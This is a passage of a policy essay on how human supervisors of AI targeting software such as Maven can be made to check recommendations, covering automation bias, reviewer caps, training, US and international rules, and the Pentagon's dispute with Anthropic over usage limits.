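US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to *Targeting Overhaul*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven cannot remove a target by itself, and human commanders still decide.

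The added public information may be the most valuable change, because the reviewers at Minab had all relied on the same false record. A website or a recent street map might contradict such a record. However, Maven still can't correct the official database. Unless a person corrects it, an error that Maven flags can stay in the database and mislead someone who is using a different system or planning a later war.

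Whether the AI review adds a real check depends on what people do about the targets it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 28 of the 40 bad recommendations and wrongly flags 48 of the 960 good ones. More than a third of the flagged targets are bad, so supervisors have good reason to examine them. Suppose they do, and catch all 28. Only 12 of the other 924 targets are bad, so checking that group is not worthwhile for the supervisor, even if the chance of being held to account doubles to 0.5.

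| Who checks | Bad targets approved, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 |
| People check everything, without AI review | 8 |
| AI reviews everything, and people check only what it flags | 12 |
| AI reviews everything, and people still check everything | 2 or 3 |

The AI review is a large improvement for a command whose staff were barely checking, but it could make matters slightly worse where staff were checking carefully, by giving them a reason to stop. This is a realistic concern at Central Command, where some staff already expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence. That expectation is more reasonable now that Maven has tools to do so, and the remaining errors will be the ones the software missed.

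NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* quotes a description of the new tools as looking for problems "that human review may have missed". People may skip that review if the AI flags nothing. Requiring them to record their own findings before they see the AI's could reduce this risk. Commanders could also require a full human check of a random sample of unflagged targets.

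A War on the Rocks essay makes the more ambitious proposal of an AI "live red team" that continually tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. A system built to find reasons for refusal could offset one built to find targets, provided the two don't share the same data and blind spots. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. It also assumes that commanders will want such a tool because their careers and perhaps their liberty are at risk. The mild consequences for those involved in the Kunduz and Kabul strikes give less confidence in that assumption.

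### Fewer targets for each reviewer

All these checks become harder to sustain as the queue grows. There is a precedent in American medicine for limiting it. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cervical cancers. Federal rules now allow a technician to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the results reported as normal. These rules apply even when a laboratory is busy.

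Capping each reviewer at 40 targets a day would allow 12 minutes per target in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 25 reviewers at each stage, which a large military could manage. A commander who personally approved every target would need 25 days, so the command would have to delegate, start earlier or shorten the list. Shortening it might not matter much if the last few hundred targets are of little value.

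Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A cap would work against that purpose, so commanders would probably resist it or seek exemptions.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany propose limiting the kind of target instead. The law of war does not require armed forces to attack lawful targets, and they used to leave many alone partly because they could not find and attack them all. AI removes much of that limit. One of their proposals would allow AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, and another would presume a strike unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed numerical limit. Armies would argue over what counts as high value, and an enemy might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians. Shereshevsky leaves open whether governments in a bitter urban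 war would destroy much less without AI.

A minimum review time seems relatively easy to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a five-second minimum for autonomous weapons, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. Five seconds might prevent a purely reflexive approval, but it is too short to examine a building. A longer minimum can't make reviewers pay attention, but it removes the reward for rushing, since a reviewer who finishes early still has to wait.

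### Training against over-reliance

Training appeals to armed forces because they already do so much of it. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the West Point experiment suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". The result is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign cadets to different training, so it can't show that training was the cause.

A small experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) provides more direct evidence. They trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid, and let some of them experience its failures during training. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. This suggests that targeting staff should practise with a system that sometimes gives them a plausible but wrong target, instead of just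 hearing a lecture about bias.

The benefit may fade after months of good recommendations. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two US Army instructors, argue from Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that people develop practical judgement by using it and gradually lose it by repeatedly deferring to AI. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but it is consistent with the case for regular practice. Planted targets could provide that practice during ordinary work. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback helped people catch rare targets afterwards.

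Training can raise the share of errors people can catch, but in the opening table even a supervisor who could catch 95% of them had no selfish reason to check. Too many staged failures in training could also teach staff to reject good advice.

### When delay costs lives

Armed forces object that checking takes time and that delaying a strike can also kill people. A launcher that drives away while a reviewer studies a photograph may fire on a town an hour later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tighter rules, accepts that the side that decides faster has a real advantage.

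The acceptable delay depends on the target. With the earlier values of 1 unit for a correct strike and 9 units of harm for a wrongful one, checking a recommendation from the 4% AI prevents an expected 0.29 units of harm. Someone who counted all the harm would accept the check if the delay gave a valid target less than about a 30% chance of escaping. If hitting the launcher were worth 10 units because it was about to fire, the limit would be only 3%. A delay may make it impossible to intercept an incoming missile, so people have to do the checking earlier, when they test and configure the weapon.

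Buildings don't move, so there is usually time to check them before a planned strike. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack without time to plan, especially in a war of choice. In the opening strikes on Iran, removing one doubtful building from a list of 1,000 would not have delayed the other 999. This answers an objection planners could raise, that the strikes were meant to cripple Iran's military before it could respond and a slow review might have lost them the element of surprise.

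If time-critical strikes get lighter checks, people in a hurry will have a reason to call their strikes time-critical. Procedures could require a commander who uses an exemption to record the reason and the time available, and auditors could start with exemptions claimed for fixed buildings.

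## What laws and military policies require of human supervisors

Armed forces could adopt most of these safeguards voluntarily, but few rules require them to. The rules mostly require a trained or responsible person to take part in an attack, and seldom change what that person stands to lose by approving a bad one.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Effect on supervisors' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
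| Law of war | States, and people who plan or decide on attacks | Do everything feasible to verify targets | Some in principle, little in practice |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US military, but not the CIA | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Senior officials must approve some weapons; almost none for operators |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Governments that endorse it, but not legally | Train people to resist automation bias | None |
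| Draft UN rules on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Human judgement and control suited to the context | None yet |
| UK policy (2022) | British forces | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | None |
| US War Powers Resolution (1973) | The president | Report hostilities; stop after 60 to 90 days unless Congress approves | A political cost, if the law applies |
| Anthropic's usage limits | Customers, by contract | A person makes the final decision to use force | None |

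The law of war comes closest to requiring an actual check. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, so a commander with an impossible schedule can argue that no further checking was feasible, though that argument is weak when the commander's own side chose the schedule.

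The law also judges each strike separately, so a commander can keep adding targets to a list without reaching a legal limit on the total harm. Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on military AI, asks whether the law has fallen behind when 1,000 strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define that phrase or require a person to approve each attack. One argument for this flexibility is that a crew facing a salvo of missiles needs a different role from an officer looking at a parked truck. But without a definition, it is hard to show that anyone has violated the standard.

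The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by how specifically the operator identifies the target. An operator who sends a missile after a particular formation of tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead tells the missile to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This puts some career risk on people far above the operator, since their names are on the approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. The second exemption probably covers the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still be tested and have controls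 that make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The headquarters officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" had misunderstood this division between operator and system.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a condition that almost any wartime request for a weapon can be said to meet. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

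### The gap for software that recommends targets

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive leaves out decision-support systems, although these already shape decisions about lethal force. They think these systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume that software that only advises leaves human judgement intact. The directive does require tests of any AI inside a weapon, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it describes the directive as not covering the use or testing of AI. The directive also covers functions such as suggesting targets to an operator, provided they belong to a weapon system. A separate platform such as Maven, which does the same job for many weapons at once, appears to fall outside it.

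*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also recommends that the directive cover targeting software. But its proposed definition covers software that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Read literally, that definition would still exclude Maven as long as a commander approves each strike. It addresses a future system more than the one the military used in Iran.

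Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose rules that would directly cover advisory software. They want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. People would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the software would have to keep readable records of its reasoning.

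Naming a person would affect incentives, though perhaps not by much. In the earlier illustration, a supervisor had a 2% chance of punishment for a wrongful strike, partly because investigators could trace only 40% of errors to an individual. If naming someone raised that share to 100%, the chance of punishment would rise to 5%. The penalty needed to make checking worthwhile would fall from 625 units to 250, which is still large. The named person might also have had no way to catch the error. A requirement to review "carefully" has a different weakness, which is that an officer who hurries can just as easily record a careful review.

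### Rewriting the directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon does not seem to have published a replacement, and a Military Times report on a congressional hearing that September still described the 2023 version as current policy. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the effect of a new version, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

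Observers disagree about the direction of the change. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the memorandum as one of two signs of a more cautious approach to AI. But the memorandum also orders agencies to speed up adoption and eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Its caution is mainly about whether AI systems are secure and under government control.

The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders and agency heads responsible "at every level of command" for obligations concerning the civil liberties and privacy of Americans. The memorandum mentions harm to civilians in war only as something AI can help to minimise. It therefore does not increase what a supervisor risks by approving a strike on the wrong building abroad.

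Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the rewrite would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations. He also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases and airspace because of an incident. Both outcomes would harm Americans, so these concerns may well persuade a political leader who gives little weight to foreign deaths. They would do less to protect people in a country where the United States has no bases to lose.

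### Policies that depend on goodwill

NDTV reports that the American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. It also says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

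The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy instead emphasises building an "AI-first" force and redesigning military work around what AI can do. If superiors judge staff by how quickly they adopt AI and how much faster they work with it, the strategy may affect behaviour more than the doctrine's warning does.

A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight and continuous monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether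 anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The office that helps teach the tenets was allowed in 2023 to hire 10 people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not formal rules. An official who ignores them therefore risks very little.

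### An approval button and the defence bill

Military Times covered a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House body that investigates but cannot write laws. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person pressing the button may lack the information, time or authority to refuse.

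The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car, and an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw panic in one man's face and told the soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The danger to Ellison might have been a reason to shoot, but he was close enough to see the man's face. Someone approving a point on a map can also refuse, but has much less reason to do so.

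Witnesses suggested ways to check whether supervisors are in control. Mysyshyn wanted tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt a system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said policymakers should consider how a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Steven Feldstein proposed collecting data from real operations on whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Feldstein's proposal would improve supervisors' incentives the most, because a supervisor is more likely to be held accountable for a mistake if the military routinely looks for mistakes.

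A defence bill before the Senate would turn some of this into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would require the Pentagon to ensure that people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". To meet that standard, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

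These records could affect incentives because they would make errors easier to discover and trace. But the bill does not require anyone to act on what the records show. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

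The bill would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. This would leave the same gap as in conventional strikes, where a person decides whether to attack a target that software may have picked. Congress had not settled the final version of the bill by October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

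### International rules

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative, is unusual in mentioning automation bias. More than 50 governments, not including Russia or China, have endorsed it and agreed that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

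The clause usefully covers recommendations as well as weapons. But a government that ignores it breaks no law, and training alone does not give supervisors a selfish reason to check.

United Nations negotiations have focused on autonomous weapons. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration of use. The Science Diplomat reported that, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

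Hehir counts 130 governments in favour of a binding instrument. This forum works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that a large majority supports. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines. The United States and Russia stayed out of the landmine treaty and might well stay out of a new one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has the most specific proposal. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and on those that target people. It would allow others only within limits, such as using them where no civilians are present. These rules depend on a vigilant supervisor much less than most do, since a weapon that may attack only radar sites at sea gives its operator few chances to kill a bystander. But the proposed ban on targeting people would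 not affect a system like Lavender, because an officer approves each name.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to deal with decision-support systems: add them to the talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or take no special approach. They think the similarities and differences between these systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that governments consider whether separate talks are needed and apply lessons about human oversight from the talks on autonomous weapons.

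The November agreement makes separate talks more attractive. Negotiators have just two years and have not agreed whether the result will be legally binding, so they would struggle to add a second, much broader technology. Waiting for them to finish also has a drawback, since a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover systems that recommend targets to people, which the AI-assisted campaigns in Gaza and Iran relied on heavily.

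### Whether a human must choose each target

In June 2026 Semafor reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

The policy Britain published in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and allows people to exercise control by setting a weapon's limits in advance. NATO's 2021 principles call for clear human responsibility but do not require a person to choose every target.

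Jamming is the most practical reason to relax the requirement that a person choose the target, because a drone that loses its link to the operator can become useless under that rule. The rule still allows the target-lock drones used in Ukraine, whose operators mark the target before the link fails. The problem arises only when jamming cuts the link earlier, while the drone is still searching for a target.

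The argument from speed is strong for missile defence, which is why American policy already exempts such defences from senior review. It is much weaker for attacks on buildings. Autonomy would also reduce the number of soldiers needed for each strike, which may be the best argument for it when a small army faces a large one. *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike needs three to six people for each small drone, so 600 soldiers can carry out only 100 to 200 such strikes at once.

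An adversary's lack of scruples justifies dropping a limit only if the limit causes serious military losses. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine. But it also finds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, although Russia has come closest. Western armies therefore have some time to experiment on their own training ranges, as CSIS recommends.

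If Britain drops the requirement, the person who activates a weapon will answer for attacks they did not choose. That person will have more reason to set tight limits if someone is likely to discover mistakes. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. If the ministry does not record this harm, its supervisors have little reason to fear causing it.

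### Making political leaders answer for remote force

The War Powers Resolution is supposed to stop an American president from fighting for long without Congress's approval. It applies when forces enter "hostilities", and presidents have argued that strikes do not count if the other side cannot shoot back. The Obama administration made this argument about Libya in 2011, and the Trump administration made a similar one in November 2025 about strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. It carried out those strikes largely with drones launched from ships out of range of return fire. On this reading, the resolution does not apply in the cases where voters have the least reason to object.

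In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener responds to Lin-Greenberg's finding that drones make leaders more willing to start military operations. Schleusener wants laws that "restore friction where political cost has diminished". Authority to use semi-autonomous lethal force would expire every two years unless Congress renewed it. Before using a new remote or AI-enabled system, agencies would have to publish a plan for preventing civilian harm, and an independent inspector general would review the plan. Each lethal action would require a named person and documented reasons. Attacks on civilian vessels would require a public report within a fixed time.

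The two-year limit would force members of Congress to vote, which they can now avoid. They might still renew the authority every time, for fear of being blamed for the next terrorist attack. A public report does not depend on their willingness to risk that blame, and it gives voters a chance to react while a campaign is still going on.

Congress would have to require such reports by law to make them last. In 2016 Barack Obama ordered yearly public figures on deaths from strikes outside war zones, including CIA strikes, but Donald Trump revoked the requirement in 2019. Schleusener also warns that a president can move strikes between the military and covert programmes, which answer to different committees and have different secrecy rules. A law that applied only to the military would give leaders a reason to use the CIA.

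Schleusener wants armed forces to reward officers who slow an operation when the risk to civilians is unclear, and to protect people who report near misses. This is one of the few proposals that address the personal consequences of refusing a strike. It would be hard to legislate because promotion boards can give another reason for passing over an officer who refused.

### Limits set by suppliers

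A company that makes an AI system can also restrict how armed forces use it. Anthropic's contracts ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions, as the Arms Control Association recounts.

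On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. The next day, Anthropic's model Claude was helping to rank targets in Iran. In June, Bloomberg still described the company as supplying the Pentagon's classified networks.

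The June memorandum turned the government's position into a general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) takes this to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not explicitly mention usage terms, and restricting use by contract is different from being able to disable a system. But after the treatment of Anthropic, other suppliers will probably read it the same way.

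The government's argument is reasonable because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and because soldiers could die if a supplier withdrew a system during a battle. But a supplier may know better than its customer how a model fails, and "any lawful use" is a loose standard when the law sets no acceptable error rate.

Even if Anthropic had won, its limits would have had little effect on how people supervised strikes in Iran. The company's terms allowed its AI to rank targets for a person to approve, and people approved the strike on the school in Minab.
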